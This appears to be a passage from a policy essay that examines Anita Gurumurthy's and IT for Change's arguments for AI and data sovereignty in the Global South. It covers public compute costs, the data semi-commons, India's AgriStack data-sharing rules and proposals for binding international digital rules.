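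In July 2026 the Forum and another coalition, the Global South Alliance, took this request to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) calls for a global public computing facility for researchers and innovators from developing countries, and says that a handful of US and Chinese companies dominate AI worldwide. Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, cites a RAND analysis in which American models received about 93% of visits to the major chatbot sites in August 2025. These visits show dominance in use but provide little evidence of who owns the computers.

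The joint statement's full text, which CIPESA (2026) reproduces, names no drafters, but IT for Change's influence is clear. It calls for a worldwide minimum standard for dignified work, pluralistic knowledge, diversified economies and "planetary flourishing". The same four aims appear as commitments in IT for Change's *ReGenAI*, a statement from a 2025 conference that Gurumurthy helped design, according to *Towards Regenerative AI* (Shobhit S., Nayyar and Vaidya, 2026). The joint statement is best read as the position of a coalition she helps to lead, since there is no evidence that she wrote it.

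Gurumurthy and Chami favour what they call regenerative AI, which Digital Watch's *AI that serves communities, not the other way round* describes as small, modular models that can run on local data. Building a rival to the largest American models is not Gurumurthy's main reason for wanting public computing power. At the Internet Governance Forum in June 2025, she said AI investment had doubled from $100 billion to $200 billion between 2022 and 2025, and that companies would use more efficient chips to build bigger models instead of saving energy. She also objected that English-centred models erase other ways of thinking. But she was unsure about the smaller models. "[A]re these smaller autonomous systems even possible?" she asked, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #64 Local AI Policy Pathways for Sustainable Digital Economies* (2025).

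Whether small models are enough probably depends on the task. A small model that identifies crop diseases and answers questions in Malayalam could be cheap to run and good enough for farmers. The largest models may remain better at designing drugs or writing complex software. If the most profitable uses of AI need those models, a country with only small ones could remain in the low-value tier that Gurumurthy wants it to escape.

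The 2023 programme criticises a US-led training initiative in the Indo-Pacific for preparing people for low-value digital work. It calls for the Technology Bank to have enough staff to train officials to regulate and develop a digital economy. It also calls for public platforms that support cooperatives. The state government of Kerala, India, was developing one for organic food, which would give farming and labour cooperatives shared tools to keep membership records and forecast revenue. Private companies could use the cooperatives' combined data, but only on terms that stopped them from monopolising what they learned.

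### What sovereign AI would cost

Brookings (2026) finds that controlling the full AI "stack", from chips to applications, is structurally infeasible for almost any country. Even for a big economy like India, Media India Group puts public funding for the national AI mission at just over $1.1 billion over several years, compared with the $2.5 trillion that the world was expected to invest in AI in 2026 alone. India's total is less than 0.05% of that. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the $2.5 trillion matches a Gartner forecast that includes software and services, and no country needs to equal the whole world's spending. But it still makes competing at every layer look hopeless for a national programme.

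India plans to make more than 38,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) available as public infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). The American company xAI put 100,000 in a single data centre in 2024, so India's total would not support a leading model even if one team had all of it. But it could support a lot of smaller work. An Indian official told the 2025 forum that subsidies had brought the price below a dollar per GPU per hour. At that price, a university team could use 64 GPUs continuously for a month for less than $47,000.

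Brookings also warns of "duplicative or stranded public investment". If several neighbouring countries each build a data centre and use it only half the time, each hour of useful computing costs them roughly twice as much as it would at full use. The chips also lose value as better ones come out, so a government can't make up for the idle time by using them later.

Even an expensive national project may leave a country dependent. Wai Sit Si Thou of UNCTAD told the same forum that Nvidia alone produced 90% of GPUs. Burcu Kilic, a technology policy researcher whose work Third World Resurgence summarises, finds that most national AI strategies end up promoting the use of AI that runs on infrastructure developed by companies like Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Europe has a similar problem, despite having much more money. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, warns that the EU could spend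 billions while deepening its reliance on systems it doesn't control.

India is pursuing independence and foreign investment at once. ISAS's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* reports that the Indian conglomerate Reliance plans to invest $110 billion over seven years in "sovereign" AI infrastructure, about a hundred times the funding for the government's AI mission. The 2026 budget also gave foreign companies a tax holiday until 2047 for global cloud services they run from Indian data centres. Both the investment and the tax holiday could put more computers in India, but neither gives the public control over them.

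A government that owns Nvidia chips in its own data centre, instead of renting a foreign cloud, can keep its services running if a cloud company raises prices or withdraws, and it decides who can see the data. It remains exposed when it needs more chips, because Nvidia can raise its prices and the United States can restrict exports. For a hospital system, control over services and data may be worth paying for even without a secure supply of chips.

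### Cheaper ways to gain control

The "CERN for AI" proposal would avoid duplication by pooling countries' resources. Sharma and Munga (2026), in *South-South AI Collaboration*, also recommend cooperation because computing power, good data and skilled people are so scarce and expensive. India has proposed a shared platform called Maitri. Pooling can keep machines busy and spread their cost, but the combined budget would still be small. Twenty countries that each contributed as much as India's AI mission would have about $22 billion, less than 1% of one year's expected world investment, and they would still buy most of their chips from Nvidia. They would also have to agree on who gets computing time and what happens if the host country cuts off a partner. The World Economic Forum (2026) thinks legal and technical assurances on such matters will determine whether shared infrastructure widens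 access or creates new dependencies.

Open models do more to reduce the cost. A country that adapts a published model avoids most of the expense of training its own, and can keep using its version if the developer stops releasing new ones. The Global Digital Justice Forum calls open source, open data and open models "necessary, but not sufficient", and the joint statement points out that open models often run on closed infrastructure. Both points are fair, but a ministry has much more bargaining power with an open model it can move between clouds than with a closed model that only one company can supply.

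Governments can use public procurement without creating a new international institution. A government is often the largest buyer of technology in its country, and it can insist on the right to keep a usable copy of its data, change supplier, and see how a system makes decisions. Such terms would have protected South Africa much better against the payments company that threatened to take its welfare database. Trade rules also interfere less here than Gurumurthy's general argument suggests. The USMCA's digital chapter does not apply to government procurement, so a health ministry could require local storage or access to source code when it buys software, subject to any separate procurement rules.

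These replies work best together, in a policy under which a government controls some layers and buys the rest. Brookings defines AI sovereignty as a range of strategies for making independent decisions, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung defines it as the ability to keep critical functions going under stress. A government could own its public data, set its contract terms, adapt open models and run sensitive services on its own machines, while buying chips and access to the most capable models from abroad. This is close to Singh's original position, which left ordinary software to the global market. It would also cost far less than building everything at home, although the most profitable parts of the AI industry would remain abroad.

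The least developed countries would probably need outside money even for this. The 2023 programme calls for aid for digital infrastructure so that, by 2030, half the value of the digital economy goes to the poorest half of people, nationally and globally. It doesn't explain how anyone would measure that value or how the aid would redirect it. Aid can also be unreliable. By the programme's own figures, the main donor countries gave 0.09% of their combined national income to the least developed countries in 2019, against a UN target of 0.15%.

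## Sovereignty for communities as well as states

Much of the industrial policy that Gurumurthy and Singh recommend would give governments more data and more computers. Her position is therefore easily confused with the view that the state should control the data collected on its territory, or the view that it should shield domestic companies from foreign ones. Unlike someone who held both views, Gurumurthy would not be content if an Indian company replaced Google and gave the Indian police whatever they asked for.

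Gurumurthy discussed community sovereignty in a podcast interview with Pandey and Wickrematunge for the magazine Himal Southasian. The magazine lists the episode under February 2020, but she probably spoke in 2019, since she described an Indian ordinance from that year as recent. She said that the sovereign in Europe is the individual user, while in South Asia sovereignty also belongs to communities and indigenous groups, including those that have long managed forests and preserved seeds. She wanted a new institution, "free of state interference", to govern data as an economic resource, and compared it to an independent judiciary.

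Gurumurthy didn't want to exclude the state. Her example of public data was a pool that the state, public universities and farming communities would all use. It would combine weather, soil and seed records with live data from small farms.

### Aadhaar and the "market-first" AI policy

Aadhaar, India's national digital identity system, gives each resident a 12-digit number tied to fingerprints and iris scans. Government departments used to keep their records in separate databases. Gurumurthy told Pandey and Wickrematunge that a digital ID lets the government centralise those records, and so "enables the state to really be a police state".

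She also described a "nexus" between the state and big capital. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the government could not make people link their bank accounts and phone numbers to Aadhaar. The 2019 ordinance let banks use Aadhaar to verify customers' identities, which she blamed on pressure from domestic companies, particularly in financial technology. This use was voluntary, so the ordinance did not simply reverse the ruling, but a customer who needs an account may not feel free to refuse. Data localisation would not help here, because the agency and many of the companies are Indian.

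Gurumurthy and Chami made a similar complaint about AI after India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. They told Kalia that India's "market-first" policy subsidises computing for domestic firms, opens public data sets to them, and offers tax incentives and intellectual property protection, with light regulation. India had recognised 161,150 start-ups by January 2025, but only some build core AI products. Gurumurthy and Chami also worry that the government's data systems for health and agriculture put too few limits on how companies may use the data.

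Gurumurthy and Chami object that the policy does too little to ensure that smaller businesses and the public benefit, whereas a protectionist would welcome most of its subsidies. They also think Indian industry has helped weaken India's position abroad, because it wants foreign capital and access to global data markets. India once recognised community rights over non-personal data and limited cross-border data flows. They say its trade agreement with the UK is now "pretty close to the mainstream agenda pushed by the Big Tech lobby". This is somewhat overstated, since the agreement restricts demands for source code but does not guarantee free data flows.

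### From community ownership to a semi-commons

IT for Change's early work on community data was closer to the state-centred view. In *Economic Rights Over Data*, Singh and Vipra (2019) argued that communities should hold the main economic rights to data about them. They counted nations, cities, villages and neighbourhoods as communities, along with groups of workers, traders and producers.

In *Data Sharing Requires a Data Commons Framework Law*, Singh and Gurumurthy (2020) turned this into a proposal for legislation. A community would own the non-personal data about it, much as it might own a pasture, and a trustee would exercise its rights. For a village or city, the trustee could be the nearest unit of government. An independent National Data Trust would decide what data companies had to share and whether they could charge for it. Companies would keep data that arose within their own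 business, and could sometimes have temporary exclusive use of community data.

But under the same proposal, data collected in a country "collectively belongs to that nation or country", and the law's aims include the rapid growth of India's digital industry. Those clauses come very close to state control and protection. A government committee that included Singh took up community ownership in a draft report later that year. Mittal (2020) argued in *Data Sharing of Non-Personal Data* that the committee's version was distinct from state ownership, but also noted the assumption that the state acts as the national community's agent. There is little difference between community and state ownership when the community is the whole nation.

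Mittal thought such a law could rest on Article 39(b) of India's constitution, which directs the state to distribute the community's "material resources" for the common good. The Supreme Court has since made that harder by ruling, in 2024, that privately owned resources do not automatically count. Courts should consider, among other things, how scarce a resource is and the effects of concentrating it in private hands. Data isn't scarce in the way land is, but Gurumurthy objects mainly to its concentration.

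In *Governing the abstract object of data*, Gurumurthy and Chami (2021) moved away from community ownership. They doubted that the rules for managing forests and pastures would work for data, because one data set can concern many communities. For example, a record of the groundwater under one village matters to every village on the same aquifer. They proposed a semi-commons instead, in which the collector of data may use it but may not exclude others who have a legal right to access it. The American legal scholar Henry Smith had used the term for medieval open fields, where peasants grew grain on their own strips but grazed their animals across the whole field.

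Gurumurthy and Chami developed the idea in *Governing the Resource of Data* (2022), which, as Cherian explains in *Who should govern our data?*, divides data into three layers. For a soil sensor, the physical layer is the sensor and the server that stores its readings. The syntactic layer is the machine-readable record, such as a row with a plot number, a time and a moisture level of 9%. The semantic layer is what the row means, in this case that the plot is dry. A company that owns the sensor and server can now keep all three layers to itself. Gurumurthy and Chami argue that possessing the equipment and the records should not give the company an exclusive right to what the records mean.

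The collector would therefore have a non-exclusive right to keep using the raw data and profiting from it, but would have to share it. Others would have a legal right to seek raw non-personal data and irreversibly anonymised aggregate data, on conditions that depend on who they are. Individuals could get the data about themselves. Public agencies would have "authority access" for legitimate public functions backed by specific legislation. Companies could get access on terms that fit the country's economic and social policies.

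Gurumurthy and Chami admit they have not worked out what should happen to "derived data and intelligence". Suppose the sensor company combines readings from 100,000 plots with loan records and learns to predict which farmers will default. A rival could ask for the raw readings, but the proposal does not settle whether it could ask for the predictions. This is a large gap because, by Gurumurthy's own account, most of the money is in the predictions. Access to raw data alone would probably help a well-equipped competitor more than a village.

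### A request for farm data

AgriStack is the Indian government's system of linked farm databases. According to the World Economic Forum's *Here's how digital public infrastructure could transform the agriculture landscape* (2023), it starts by establishing basic facts, such as whether someone is a farmer and which land they own, and aims to let private companies use the data to develop new services. In *Designing an effective data-sharing framework for AgriStack* (2025), Gurumurthy, Chami and Lakra recommended rules for the system that would put much of the semi-commons into practice.

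Suppose a woman with one hectare in Karnataka hires a company to harvest her crop, and its machine records the yield and soil moisture. The company holds those readings, and the state government holds the record of her land, tenancy and crops. As Gurumurthy and colleagues read the EU's Data Act, it would give her no claim to the readings because she neither owns nor leases the machine. They would make her a "data originator" because the data came from her land. She could see the readings and take them, along with essential inferences from them, to another provider. No contract could waive these rights. Her rights over non-personal data would attach to the farm rather than to her, which gives continuity but could favour a landowner over a tenant who does the farming.

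Suppose an insurance start-up wants five years of yields from the whole district to price crop cover. It would apply to a new regulator, the Agriculture Data Access Board, which would assess the risks to fundamental rights and the public interest. The start-up would have to explain how it would prevent discrimination by its model, such as extreme premiums for the smallest farmers. Gurumurthy and colleagues think individual consent would be difficult to manage for aggregate data like this, so they would give the public the right to be informed and consulted, and to audit how the data is used.

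If the Board approved the request, it would issue a permit, valid for at most five years, that set out the purpose, the fees and the tools the start-up could use. The start-up would also have to return any enriched data set to the pool. This condition resembles the "no free-riding" rule in Gurumurthy's 2023 programme, and it matters because government records will probably make up most of AgriStack at first.

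To offer the woman a personal quote, the start-up would need her consent for that particular purpose. A farmer producer organisation, a business that farmers own jointly, could manage such requests for her.

The state might also need data, for instance to respond to a crop failure. Gurumurthy and colleagues want the government to consider requiring companies to share data in such cases, including inferences that intellectual property law might otherwise protect. This and the farmer's right to take inferences to a new provider would partly close the gap over derived data, but a rival insurer or a cooperative would still have no general right to the start-up's model.

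Farmers would have much less say over the district's data than over their own. Their organisations "may be empanelled" to help assess requests, but the Board would decide, and it could approve a request even if a village objected during the consultation. That is a weak form of sovereignty, especially for an indigenous group that wants to keep knowledge about its seeds from outsiders altogether.

The Board's independence is also uncertain. Gurumurthy and colleagues want a statute to define its powers, but they don't say who would appoint its members. The central government appoints the members of India's Data Protection Board. If it also appointed this Board's members, the Board would be less independent than the judiciary-like body Gurumurthy described in the podcast.

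### Rules above the state

Gurumurthy and Chami set out their proposal for international law in *Towards a Global Digital Constitutionalism* (2021), which they wrote for the UN's 75th anniversary. They want international rules to limit what powerful people and institutions may do in the digital economy, as a constitution does. They argued that small groups of countries and private standards bodies were increasingly writing the rules, and that the UN had been too soft on corporate rule-making. In their view, the UN Secretary-General's 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation had failed to fix this.

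They have since applied the idea to AI. They told Kalia that a binding international framework should treat training data as a commons, because companies built their models on knowledge that whole societies produced. The framework would also cover the ability to innovate with AI, so that a few companies could not monopolise it.

Gurumurthy's support for a binding framework is strong evidence that she isn't simply defending Indian power. If Indian companies came to dominate farm data in Nepal or Kenya, a digital nationalist in Delhi could count that as a success. The framework would give farmers there claims against those companies and would also limit India's government at home, so a nationalist would have little reason to want it.

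But the states she wants to restrain would have to agree to the rules. Mittal, in *Constitutionalism to Decolonize Global Data Law Development*, warns that international law made between states can ignore differences of power within them. A government that neglects its forest communities would negotiate on their behalf. Yilma (2025), in *Reimagining digital constitutionalism*, describes a wider dispute in which critics object to using the word "constitutionalism" for what they see as mere regulation. That criticism would apply less to a binding framework with enforcement powers, but Gurumurthy and Chami don't know how to get one. They called this "the million-dollar question". Governments did not give them what they wanted even in the Global Digital Compact, which is non-binding.

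### Protectionism and abuse by the state

Critics can still call Gurumurthy's measures protectionist. One test is whether a rule treats an Indian company better than a foreign one that does the same thing. The proposed AgriStack rules don't, since Reliance would need a permit and would have to return enriched data, just as Google would. Duties to share data fall hardest on the biggest collectors, many of them foreign, but that alone doesn't make the duties protectionist.

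Her opposition to national treatment in trade agreements fails the test because she is defending a government's freedom to favour local companies. The semi-commons could pass or fail. If companies' access depends on national economic policy, a government could decide to admit only domestic applicants.

Gurumurthy responds that equal rules preserve inequality when one side already has the data, the money and the users. This is a serious argument for some protection, but it does not show that her policies avoid protectionism. A government would still need to know when to stop helping a domestic company. Her own criticism of India's AI policy shows how easily that help can continue without much public benefit.

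The danger of abuse is harder to answer. Wickrematunge asked Gurumurthy whether states that spy on their critics should be custodians of data, when nobody in power has much incentive to protect privacy. She called this "the worst of all paradoxes" and proposed new democratic institutions to check both the state and companies. The AgriStack recommendations add a legal test from the Supreme Court's 2017 privacy ruling, which requires an intrusion to have a basis in statute and be proportionate to its purpose. She could also point out that governments can often demand data from companies, so leaving it with them is not safe either.

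Those are reasonable safeguards where courts are independent. But she did not explain why a government that benefits from surveillance would create an institution it couldn't control. Anonymisation may not protect people either. Cherian recounts Gurumurthy and Chami's own example of temperature and motion sensors, whose readings can reveal a household's habits when a company combines them with other data. Farm records have the same problem, because anyone who can match a plot to a public land register can identify the farmer.

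*Data as an economic good, data as a commons, and data governance*, a review of the economics literature, raises a different objection. It concludes that governing data as an economic good only leads to more data production. Requiring companies to return enriched data does give them a reason to produce more of it. Gurumurthy and colleagues also want companies to collect only the data they need and use it only for a stated purpose, but they don't explain how to reconcile these limits with their wish for a bigger pool of data.

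### Who can represent a community?

In *Through thick and thin*, Fia and van Maanen (2025) complain that writers on data commons rarely explain what they mean by "community". The word can refer to people harmed by a data practice, people who choose to pool their data, or everyone who lives in a city. These groups often want different things. Fia and van Maanen also question whether a model of self-government imposed from above is legitimate.

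They point out that Elinor Ostrom, the leading scholar of shared resources, warned against using her design principles as a blueprint. Singh and Gurumurthy had suggested exploring how those principles could apply to data, but left the rules for choosing trustees to be worked out later. Ostrom's first principle is to define clear group boundaries, which is very hard when the same record concerns a village, a caste, a trade and a river basin.

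The semi-commons gives several groups access to the same soil records, so there is no need to choose one owner. But when a cooperative wants to release the records and a neighbouring village wants to withhold them, somebody has to decide, and in the AgriStack version that is the Board. The solution to weak community representation is therefore to rely more on a public regulator. An accountable regulator may well be better than a platform, but this makes Gurumurthy's position less distinct from the state-centred one than her language of community sovereignty implies.

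Communities can also mistreat their own members. When Kalia asked whether a community-led approach would automatically oppose caste, Gurumurthy and Chami appealed to the Indian constitution's right to equality. They want a general law that makes AI subject to fundamental rights, including affirmative action, with new bodies to enforce it. This is a good answer because village leaders, who may belong to a dominant caste, would not have the final word. Gurumurthy and colleagues are less careful about farmer producer organisations, which they describe as having the community's trust. An organisation that sells its members' crops has its own commercial interest in their data, and landless labourers may not belong to it.

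In *Sovereignty*, Rafael Grohmann (2026), a media scholar at the University of Toronto, starts with a community that had already organised itself, Brazil's Homeless Workers Movement, with which he works. The movement set up a technology sector in 2018, which runs a service for hiring its activists for building and domestic work and teaches coding in poor suburbs. Its aim is "popular digital sovereignty", meaning that communities control technology with the state's help where they can get it, and without or against the state where they can't. Like Gurumurthy, Grohmann thinks that treating sovereignty as a contest between states and Big Tech leaves out the question of who benefits. He points out that cloud companies now sell governments "sovereignty" as local data centres that the companies still own. He relies much less on legislation than she does. The movement has members who can make decisions,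 so it doesn't need a regulator to work out who represents it, but it can't force a large platform to share its records, which the legal rights Gurumurthy proposes might do. Grohmann calls projects like this "prototypes of struggles" and objects to judging them as finished products.
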